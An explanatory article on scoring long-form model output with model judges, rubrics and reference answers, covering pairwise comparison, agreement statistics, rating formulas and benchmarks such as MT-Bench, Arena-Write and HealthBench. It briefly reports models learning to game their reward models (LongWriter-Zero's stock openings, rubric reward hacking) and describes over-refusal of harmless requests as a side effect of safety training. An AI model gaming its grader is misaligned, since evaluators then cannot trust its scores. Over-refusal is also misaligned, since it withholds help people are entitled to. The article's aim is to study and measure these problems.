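# Evaluating the quality of long-form generated text with model judges and rubrics

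## What makes long texts hard to score, and the terms used

Evaluating long-form text means judging the quality of writing that runs from several paragraphs to many pages, such as a market report, a short story or a full answer to a medical question. Language models now produce a great deal of this writing (long-form output), and because human readers are slow and expensive, other language models, called model judges, do most of the grading. Researchers disagree about how a model judge should work. Some ask a strong model for one overall verdict, some give it written criteria, and others give it an expert's answer to compare with or have it check the text's claims one by one. Others consider human experts the only real standard and every model judge a substitute that needs testing against them.

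Long texts are hard to score first of all because they have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two questions. The first is multiple-choice and asks what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The right answer is the letter A, and a one-line program can mark it. The second asks how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples, and no simple program can mark that. One model's reply kept repeating itself about the money supply, while another's discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the second reply and called it accurate, even though it said that bond purchases push mortgage rates up, the reverse of their usual effect. So even a short open-ended answer can get a good mark despite a mistake that an economist would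 spot at once.

Longer texts leave more room for good answers to differ. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies deep research systems, which search the web and write reports on what they find. It describes two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One models total demand under several scenarios and argues that demand could hold steady if higher spending per person makes up for a smaller elderly population. The other divides the market by age, income and living arrangement, and points to home care for people living alone and travel for active retirees. Both do what the task asked, but each would fail if scored against an answer key based on the other.

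Quality also has several dimensions, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. That decision can change which of two reports wins, even if their scores on each dimension stay the same. Wu and colleagues score responsiveness to the task, evidence, insight and readability, with weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20. Suppose report A gets 90, 90, 60 and 60, and report B gets 70, 70, 85 and 85. A wins 78 to 76 with those weights, but B wins 77.5 to 75 if all four dimensions count equally.

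Some faults in a long text are not visible in any single sentence. Every paragraph of a report can read well while the sections fail to form an argument. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades "global coherence", meaning whether each section has a clear role in the overall argument, and points out that checks of individual facts and of fluency do not measure this. Contradictions can also span sections. *TVIR* (2026), a work on research agents that combine text and images, defines a contradiction as two or more statements that cannot all be true together, where the report offers no explanation for the conflict. If section 2 of a report gives a sample of 412 firms and section 9 gives 380 for the same analysis, a reader who sees only one of those sections cannot detect the contradiction. Coverage is even harder to score, because an omission leaves no wrong sentence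 to find and the grader has to know what the report should have included.

People also find long texts hard to judge. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, asked volunteers to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers. The volunteers took about two minutes per pair and said the length made this difficult, especially when an answer was partly right and then repeated or contradicted itself. Most were computer science students, often unfamiliar with the history or biology in the answers. The system's answers averaged 187 words, and at the same pace, comparing two 5,000-word reports would take nearly an hour.

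### Counting shared words

Before model judges, researchers mostly scored generated text by its overlap with human text. IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It counts how many of the words and sequences of up to four words in the text being scored, called the candidate, also occur in a human translation. It caps the credit for repeated words and penalises candidates that are too short. ROUGE followed in 2004, mainly for summaries, and mainly measures how much of the human text appears in the candidate. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. These measures work reasonably well when good answers resemble one another, as translations of the same sentence tend to.

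Two good answers to an open-ended question can have almost no words in common. Suppose the question is "Why do cities plant street trees?" and the human answer is "Trees cool the street in summer and soak up rain." A model writes "Shade lowers pavement temperatures, and roots absorb stormwater." This is a good answer, but the only word it shares with the human one is "and". BLEU gives it zero because no two-word run matches. A second model writes "Trees heat the street in summer and soak up rain," which matches nine of the human answer's ten words in the right order, although its main claim is false.

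Krishna and colleagues showed the same failure on a larger scale. They built a system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, then scored some deliberately useless answers for comparison.

| Answer scored | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Human answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
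| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| The leaderboard-topping system | 24.4 |

The system scored higher than people on this measure, but when volunteers compared its answers with the longest human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%; the rest were ties. The two most similar human answers to a question scored only 26.2 against each other on average, ten points more than an answer entirely off the subject.

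### Model judges, rubrics and references

A model judge works from a prompt, which contains the task, the text or texts to grade, and instructions. Some judges are general-purpose models, and others have had extra training for the job. There are three protocols:

- **Pointwise scoring:** the judge grades one text on its own, with a number or a label.
- **Pairwise comparison:** the judge receives two texts for the same prompt and picks the better one or, where the instructions allow it, declares a tie.
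- **Listwise ranking:** the judge receives three or more texts at once and puts them in order.

Zheng and colleagues noted that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison detects small differences better but needs many more judgments, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts. Wu and colleagues collected reports from nine systems on 40 tasks, which gives 360 reports to score pointwise but 1,440 pairs to compare, and they judged each pair twice, once in each order. Listwise ranking would need only 40 prompts, but if each report had 5,000 words, each prompt would hold 45,000 words. The judge may be biased under any of these protocols. Zheng and colleagues found that the order and length of the answers could sway a verdict, and perhaps their authorship too.

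Evaluators usually summarize pairwise results as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. The rate depends on how ties are counted. A model with five wins, two ties and three losses has a win rate of 50% if ties count as losses, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 62.5% if ties are excluded.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a text. A reference is a text or a set of facts, usually from an expert, that the judge compares the text with. This invented prompt for pointwise scoring contains both:

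> Grade the report below, which advises a coastal town on whether to build a sea wall. For each criterion, answer "met" or "not met" and give your reason.
>
> 1. States the correct cost of the wall. (3 points)
> 2. Compares the wall with at least one alternative. (2 points)
> 3. Uses the same flood estimate throughout. (2 points)
>
> Reference: the engineers' survey puts the cost at €14 million.

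The judge might mark criterion 1 as met because the report gives €14 million, and criterion 2 as met because it discusses restoring the dunes. It might mark criterion 3 as not met because the forecast flood is 1.8 metres in section 2 but 2.4 metres in section 6. The score is then 5 points out of 7, or 71%. Without the reference, the judge would have to accept the cost unchecked or rely on information from its training. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt would contain two reports and an instruction to choose which one handles each point better.

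Real rubrics are longer. Wu and colleagues use 20 to 39 criteria per task and split them by protocol. The judge can check some criteria in a single report, such as whether a spending estimate states its assumptions, but needs a pairwise comparison for others, such as whether a scenario model helps the reader more than a breakdown by type of consumer. Many rubrics also describe what each grade looks like. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which covers reports for investors, the prompt for comprehensiveness describes a "Good" report as one with solid figures, consistent sources and a clear link to the company's valuation, but no scenarios. An "Excellent" report adds scenarios and a comparison with similar companies.

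### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with expert verdicts or others they trust. This is called meta-evaluation, and it uses a few statistics.

The simplest measure of agreement between a model judge and a human expert is accuracy on pairs. If both choose the better report in each of ten pairs and make the same choice in eight, accuracy is 80%. Random guessing would get 50%, or about 33% if "tie" is a third option. Wu and colleagues' evaluation method matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86.25%, with ties allowed.

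Rank correlation compares whole orderings and runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If an expert ranks four reports A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, Kendall's coefficient compares the six possible pairs. Five are in the same order and one is reversed, so the result is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference between each report's two positions. B and C each differ by one place, so the result is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15), or 0.8. Because the same rankings give different values, a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient it is. It also matters whether the judge ranked systems or individual reports. A ranking of systems averages over many reports, so a judge can rank systems correctly while making many mistakes on individual reports.

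Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose an expert accepts 90 of 100 reports and rejects 10. A judge also accepts 90, and the two agree on 84 acceptances and 4 rejections. Observed agreement is 88%, but two graders who each accepted 90% of reports at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33.

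Macro-F1 deals with rare labels in a different way. For each label, F1 combines two shares: how many of the judge's uses of the label were right (precision), and how many of the cases that deserved it the judge found (recall). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the example F1 is 0.93 for "accept" and only 0.40 for "reject", and macro-F1 is 0.67. Compare a useless judge that accepts everything:

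| | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the example | 88% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Judge that accepts everything | 90% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The useless judge has the higher accuracy, so a percentage alone is weak evidence when one verdict is much more common than the others. The 86.25% that Wu and colleagues report is stronger evidence because it comes with a kappa of 0.746. There is no agreed threshold for a good kappa, but a common rule of thumb calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. On a separate test of recognising changes in quality across 119 controlled revisions, the method reached a macro-F1 of 64.2%, against 37.8% for pointwise scoring with the same coverage. The 64.2% doesn't contradict the 86.25%, because the material and the measure both differ, but it does suggest that one headline figure is a poor guide to how a judge will do on another task.

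### Safety training and refusal

Safety training is meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. A developer may train the model on dangerous requests, such as one for help making a nerve agent, paired with the replies it should give, which are often refusals. Or the developer may use reinforcement learning to reward the model for handling such requests well. Both methods change parameters that also produce the model's ordinary answers, so they can have side effects. One is over-refusal, where the model declines all or part of a harmless request, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Another possible effect is implicit quality loss, where the model answers, but less usefully than it would have without the training. For example, a patient who asks about a drug's side effects might get two vague paragraphs and advice to see a doctor. Because most requests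 are harmless, even a small loss would affect many users. Developers who detect the loss can try to repair the training without giving up the protection. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but detecting quality loss requires grading long answers, ideally from a matched pair, meaning two models trained alike except for the safety training under study.

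## The case for a single overall verdict from a strong model

The simplest way to use a model judge is to show it two texts and ask which is better overall. One argument for doing so is that people judge writing this way. An editor with room for one of two short stories reads both and picks one. If she scored plot, dialogue and pacing separately and added up the points, the total might favour the story she liked less. How much a fault matters depends on the rest of the text, and you can't settle that with a list written in advance. Flat dialogue can ruin one story but suit another whose narrator barely speaks to anyone. A capable model may judge in the same way as the editor, because it has learned from a huge range of human writing. As Zheng and colleagues point out, developers often train chat models on human preferences too, which should bring their verdicts closer to people's.

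The other half of the case is that comparing is easier than grading. A grader who scores stories out of 10 has to keep the same idea of a 7 across hundreds of stories, while one who chooses between two stories needs no scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory behind such comparisons in the 1920s, and schools now use them to mark essays. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that teachers with the same rubric disagree about marks, and often disagree with their own marks a few weeks later. The company sells comparative judgement, so it has an interest in this claim, but it has also used the method to assess nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, by Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, also describes comparison as a method that has become more common.

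Model judges have similar trouble with absolute scores. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As an agent improves, its answers to the same request become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When a judge scored such a group of answers several times, each answer's score varied randomly by about as much as the scores differed between answers.

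Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested pairwise comparison on questions with known answers. They had 10 to 27 models answer each of five benchmarks in free text, including school mathematics and factual questions. A small judge model, gpt-oss-20b, saw pairs of answers without the solution and picked the one it considered more likely to be correct. On four benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6 to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy. The fifth, SimpleQA, was far too hard for the judge, which answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly on its own. Its comparisons still put 80% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 62% when it marked each answer separately as right or wrong.

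Comparing answers loses its advantage with a better judge. With OpenAI's o3, marking answers one at a time worked slightly better on average. The questions had right answers, and Remeli and Hardt leave open whether the result holds for open-ended writing.

All of this supports comparing texts more than it supports judging them whole. The two are usually done together, but the judge in *ArenaRL* compares answers using a detailed rubric in its prompt, so an evaluator could accept everything above and still want written criteria.

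### The procedure, step by step

Arena-Write, a benchmark from *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), is a good example because 40% of its 100 writing instructions call for more than 2,000 words. The instructions are similar to those real users give.

The model under test answers every prompt, and the evaluators pair each answer with answers from six fixed opponents, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a total of 600 comparisons per model. Using fixed opponents keeps the number of comparisons down, but two new models are never compared directly, even if both beat the opponents easily.

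The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then receives the instruction and both answers. Its prompt includes some guidance, as prompts for an "overall" verdict usually do: it lists relevance and completeness, writing quality, creativity, detail, and tone. The judge must give an explanation and one of five verdicts, which range from "significantly better" for the first answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the second. The prompt sets no weights and requires no separate marks, so the weighting is left to the judge.

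Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so a careful evaluator runs each comparison twice, with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when GPT-4 prefers the same answer in both orders, and treat split verdicts as ties. Zhang and colleagues have the judge score both answers in each order and add up each answer's scores. Choosing the order at random needs only one run per comparison, and the effect of position should even out over many comparisons.

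Suppose a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and a model wins both times on 48 of 100 prompts, loses both times on 28, and gets a verdict that changes with the order on 24. If those 24 count as ties, each worth half a win, the model's win rate is 60%. The win rate doesn't show whether the tied answers were equally good or the judge was just following the order. Ties also carry less information than wins or losses. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* that a ranking needs more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent.

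A win rate is more precise when it is based on more comparisons. With 100 independent comparisons and no ties, a 60% win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the two models could be nearly equal. With 600 comparisons, the margin is about 4 points.

### From win rates to ratings

A 60% win rate against a weak opponent means less than 60% against a strong one. To put all models on one scale, evaluators turn verdicts into ratings, most often with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model i gets a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

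P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the probabilities.

Leaderboards usually show these strengths on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, where the same formula becomes

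P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

If p is the win rate, the gap between two ratings is 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). For a 60% win rate, p / (1 − p) is 1.5, so the gap is 400 × 0.176, or about 70 points. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 191 points, and a 90% win rate to about 382.

With more than two models, the ratings also predict results. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should be rated 141 points above C and win 69% of their comparisons. Suppose A wins only 60% of them, and each pair has been compared equally often. No set of ratings fits all three results, so the best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. Those ratings predict that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time and A beats C 63% of the time, each about three percentage points off. The fit is even worse when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If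 the margins are equal, all three models get the same rating.

Elo's original method instead updates ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − the expected result), where K is a constant, often 32 in chess. With K at 32, a model with a 60% chance of winning gains 12.8 points if it wins and loses 19.2 if it loses. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the verdicts. This makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but not for a fixed set of texts. *Ranking Unraveled* (2025) lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with using Elo for language models. When Remeli and Hardt compared four ways of combining verdicts, Bradley-Terry came closest on average to the ranking by accuracy. Many scores labelled "Elo" are now calculated with Bradley-Terry.

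### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence that a model's overall verdict can substitute for a person's comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-part questions for MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and mathematics. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 compared six models' answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

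Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors asked two anonymous models the same question and voted for the better reply. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month, and Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the pairs of replies from a sample of 3,000 votes.

| Agreement between | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench (first answers) | 85% | 66% |
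| Two people, MT-Bench (first answers) | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and people, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, which did much to make model judges respectable. But the 85% agreement figure excludes more than a third of the MT-Bench comparisons, because people or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Agreement also depended on how far apart the models were in quality, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The study only modestly supports comparing answers over grading them individually. When GPT-4 scored answers one at a time, it also agreed with people 85% of the time excluding ties, though this fell to 60% when ties were included.

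GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so newer models needed harder tests. Its successors include Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which later added a correction for length. In both, a model compares answers in pairs, and the results are meant to reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking without human voters. Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026, is still running and now also covers images and video, but its votes are still quick overall impressions. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a rival writing leaderboard, argues that users often spend only a few seconds on a vote and miss faults in long stories. In one of its examples, a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair.

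### Current writing benchmarks

Arena-Write shows how much further apart models' scores can be when a judge compares texts than when it grades them. Wu, Bai and colleagues also tested their models on WritingBench, where a small trained judge grades each text from 1 to 10 on criteria written for the prompt.

| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write rating |
|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 | 1447 |
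| Qwen3-235B | 8.68 | 1343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.60 | 1185 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.95 | 1236 |

LongWriter-Zero and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by 0.09 points on WritingBench. On Arena-Write they are 262 Elo points apart, which implies an expected win rate of about 82% for the higher-rated model. But a wide spread doesn't make a ranking correct, since a judge that consistently favors the wrong qualities would also spread the models out. Wu, Bai and colleagues trained LongWriter-Zero partly on scores from a reward model, a model that grades texts during training. They built that reward model from Qwen2.5-72B, which is also the judge for Arena-Write, so the training may have taught LongWriter-Zero to produce text that this judge favors.

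Other judges also preferred LongWriter-Zero. On about 200 separate prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging each pair in both orders and ties counted as half a win, it won more than 62% of comparisons against each of six strong models. Human annotators compared it with two of the six and also preferred it, though they called more ties, which lowered its win rate a little. So its lead doesn't depend on one judge, although the size of the lead might.

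Version 3 of EQ-Bench Creative Writing combines grading with comparison. An earlier version could no longer separate the best models because they all scored so high. The new prompts target things that models do badly, such as humour, romance, physical space and unusual narrators. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model writes three pieces for each of 32 prompts. The judge first grades all 96 pieces against a rubric, which gives the model a provisional rating. It then compares the pieces with those of similarly ranked models, where the result is least predictable, and records how clear each win is. The final ratings use Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Codesota names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while other descriptions name its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

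Lech Mazur's story benchmark no longer uses absolute grades. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the old design, in which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven model judges answered 16 questions about each story, and the score was their average grade from 0 to 10. In later versions, judges compare two stories at a time, and the ratings come from a Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal distribution.

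The move was probably made because averaged grades no longer separated good stories well, as had happened at EQ-Bench. The old rubric probably made this worse. It asked about six aspects of craft and how well the story used each of the ten elements, so the elements made up more than half the grade if all questions counted equally. Two competent models could both use the elements well and get similar averages, even if one wrote much better stories.

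A drawback of the new ratings is that they depend on which models are in the pool. They centre on zero, so if a very strong model joins, the others' ratings can fall although their stories haven't changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability and needs scores with a fixed scale, so it stopped updating its data at the last 0–10 leaderboard, which is from August 2025 and covers 50 models. A top rating also doesn't show that a model's stories are any good, because one model comes first even if every model fails at the task, as Remeli and Hardt note.

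### What a win rate leaves out

The main objection to overall verdicts is that a win rate doesn't show what made the winning text better. Two models might each beat the same opponent 60% of the time, one because its prose is livelier and the other because it gets fewer facts wrong. Their scores are identical, though a publisher would choose the first and a hospital the second. A developer whose model drops from 60% to 50% can't tell from the win rate what to fix.

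A model's score can also rise because the model has picked up a bad habit. While training LongWriter-Zero, Wu, Bai and colleagues found that it had started using stock openings such as "Early morning...", because the reward model, which had learned from people's overall preferences between texts, reliably scored them well. Someone had to read the stories to find out why the scores had gone up.

Defenders of overall verdicts reply that a judge can explain its verdict. The Arena-Write prompt already includes an instruction to do this, and Zheng and colleagues count explanations among the main advantages of model judges. When their human graders disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The graders found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Evaluators can also publish descriptions next to a rating. In a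 sister benchmark on emotional intelligence, EQ-Bench has the judge score how warm, assertive or moralising each model is, and those scores don't affect the ranking.

The reply is only partly convincing. GPT-4 also gave clear reasons for its verdict on the bond-purchase answers but missed the mistake about mortgage rates. A person who changes their mind after reading a fluent explanation may have noticed something new, or may just have found the explanation persuasive. An explanation is also not a record of what caused the verdict.

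An experiment can test causes more directly. Remeli and Hardt suspected that their judges disliked answers that kept repeating themselves after the final line, so they added such repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the chance that o3 chose the first answer fell from 65% to 29% if the repetition was in that answer and rose to 81% if it was in the other. When only one answer was correct, the repetition made little difference. This method works well for testing one cause at a time, but only causes the evaluator already suspects.

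A developer who wants to know why a model lost also has to sort the judge's explanations, 600 of them for a run of Arena-Write, into categories such as weak structure, invented facts or the wrong tone. Those categories are a list of criteria that the developer could have given the judge at the start.

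## The case for scoring against written criteria

A rubric gives the judge a list of things to check before it starts grading. *HelloBench* (2024), an early benchmark for long outputs, argues that models are poor at grading a long text as a whole but read well enough to answer specific questions about it. For example, a judge may not be able to say reliably whether a 5,000-word report is good, but it can probably tell whether the report compares a sea wall with an alternative.

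Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found some support for this in medicine. They took answers that practitioners had approved, edited each into a less desirable version, and had judges of several sizes score both from 1 to 10. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric for the question. Small judges gained the most, which matters to anyone who can't afford to run the best model on every text.

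A rubric also lets other people check the judge's verdicts. If the judge marks a medical answer as failing to mention a dangerous drug interaction, a doctor can search the answer for it and correct that one verdict without regrading the rest. A doctor who disagrees with an overall score of 6 out of 10 has nothing specific to dispute.

The separate verdicts also show where a text failed, which an overall verdict mostly hides. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates that if a judge weighs K criteria equally to choose the better of two texts, its choice carries only about 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. With ten criteria, a developer would need about a hundred overall verdicts to learn as much about a model's use of sources as from one comparison on sources alone. The calculation assumes that the judge adds up the criteria, and defenders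 of overall verdicts would object that a good judge doesn't judge that way.

### Choices in designing a rubric

Teachers distinguish holistic rubrics from analytic ones. With a holistic rubric, the grader considers all the criteria together and gives one grade, for example a B for an essay that is "well argued, with a few weak sources". With an analytic rubric, the grader judges the argument and the sources separately. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) applies the same distinction to prompts for model judges. The Arena-Write prompt is close to a holistic rubric because it lists several qualities but asks for one verdict. The arguments for written criteria mainly support analytic rubrics.

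Criteria can be general or written for a single prompt. A general criterion such as "the response is concise" can be reused unchanged, but it doesn't test whether a report on the sea wall gives the right cost. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on both kinds, and the general list gave worse results. Many benchmarks mix the two. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 criteria, and about 42% of the criteria occur in only one case.

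A criterion can be scored yes or no, or on a scale. Yes-or-no criteria have to be narrow because they don't allow partial credit. If a criterion is "gives the cost of the wall and who will pay for it" and the report gives only the cost, either verdict is half wrong. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, therefore requires each criterion to test exactly one thing. It also bars overlapping criteria, so that one fact can't earn points twice. Judges tend to be lenient with criteria that combine two requirements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analysed roughly 53,000 points that judges had wrongly awarded, and about a third were for texts that had only one of two required elements.

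Most rubrics also give some criteria more points than others, and many include negative criteria, which deduct points for mistakes such as recommending a harmful treatment. Weights matter less in training than one might expect. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on a medical test after training with weighted criteria and 38.8% after training without the weights. Removing the negative criteria made no difference, but a model had written them and may not have anticipated the mistakes that mattered.

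Finally, the judge can grade the criteria one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) favors separate judgments because of the halo effect, in which graders who like one aspect of a text tend to score the others higher too. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, measured the difference using balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on criteria that the text meets and on criteria that it doesn't. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it graded each criterion separately and 70.4% when it graded the whole list in one reply, giving its reasons in both cases. Separate grading with reasons also narrowed the range of scores that three judges gave the same set of answers, from 55–80% when they graded whole lists without reasons to 62–74%.

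The test by Pan and colleagues may exaggerate the advantage of grading each criterion separately. They kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed while grading whole lists, and their answer key came mostly from models grading one criterion at a time. Separate grading also requires much more processing for long texts. With 30 criteria and a 5,000-word report, the judge processes 150,000 words instead of 5,000.

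### From verdicts to a score

The usual formula divides the points a text earns by the most it could earn:

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose someone has taken too many paracetamol tablets and asks a model what to do. An invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call a poison centre or emergency services now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
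| Asks how many tablets they took and when | +7 | No | 0 |
| Explains that liver damage can occur before symptoms appear | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Suggests that they make themselves vomit | −8 | Yes | −8 |

An answer meets the last criterion by making the mistake it describes. This answer earns 7 of a possible 22 points, for a score of 0.32. Without the mistake it would score 15/22, or 0.68. An answer that made the mistake and met no other criterion would score −0.36, although some versions of the formula raise negative scores to zero.

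Mahmoud and colleagues give a different formula, which awards points for avoiding a mistake and divides by all the points, positive and negative. Under it, the answer in the table scores 15/30, or 0.50, and a blank answer scores 8/30, or 0.27, because it avoids the mistake of suggesting vomiting. Scores from two benchmarks may therefore differ even if the rubrics and the verdicts are identical.

Under both formulas, smaller merits can offset a serious omission. An answer that asks about the tablets and explains the liver damage, but never tells the person to call for help, scores 12/22, or 0.55. That is higher than the score of the answer in the table, and arguably neither should pass.

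Zheng, Li and colleagues partly address this problem with a threshold. Their 30 criteria count equally, and a text that meets fewer than 10 scores 0. A text that meets 10 or more scores (s − 9)/21, where s is the number of criteria met, so meeting 12 earns 0.14 instead of the 0.40 a plain average would give. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. A text can still score above 0 by meeting ten minor criteria while missing the vital one.

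The threshold of 10 is the average number of criteria that physicians' own answers met, only about a third of the list. The models met more, but the comparison is rough because GPT-5.1 graded their answers, while other physicians graded the physicians' answers. Physicians probably write shorter answers and leave out points they consider obvious. Answers that cover more points score higher on a long checklist, but an expert may have good reasons to cover fewer.

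### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by models. 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, and the median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 grades the response against each one in a separate request.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the conversations to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, about 30% described something the answer should avoid. About 85% of all the criteria were each specific to a single conversation. The rest came from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

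OpenAI tested the GPT-4.1 grader against 60,896 physician verdicts on whether particular answers met those 34 criteria. The grader agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

GPT-4.1's score of 0.71 is a macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, so it doesn't mean that the grader is right 71% of the time. The physicians marked the criteria as met in 77% of their verdicts, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scores much higher because it also recognises many of the criteria that the physicians marked as not met.

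A perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target either, because physicians disagree with one another. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, uses the same scale and reports a macro-F1 of 0.756 between its two physicians. On a small set of English cases that also occur in HealthBench, agreement was 0.728 between physicians and about 0.67 between model graders and physicians. So a figure near 0.71 puts the grader close to a typical physician, perhaps slightly below.

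Replacing a few unusual physicians wouldn't raise the limit much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the individual case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split on borderline ones.

However, the test covers only the 34 shared criteria, while most of the benchmark consists of criteria written for single conversations. Checking whether an answer mentions a specific drug may be easier than judging whether a referral is clear, but the 0.709 isn't evidence of that. Random grading errors mostly cancel out in a model's overall score, but a consistent bias would not, for example if GPT-4.1 favoured answers from other OpenAI models.

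### HelloBench, WritingBench and Autorubric

*HelloBench* applied checklists to long outputs before HealthBench existed. It has 647 prompts in 38 subcategories, with four to six yes-or-no questions per subcategory. Human annotators answered the questions about sample texts and gave each text an overall score. *HelloBench* then weighted the questions to make the checklist results match the overall scores as closely as possible. After that, a model judge only had to answer the questions. This is a sensible compromise with the view that quality is more than a sum of parts, since people's overall impressions determine how much each part counts. But all prompts in a subcategory share the same questions, so the checklist can't test requirements specific to a single prompt.

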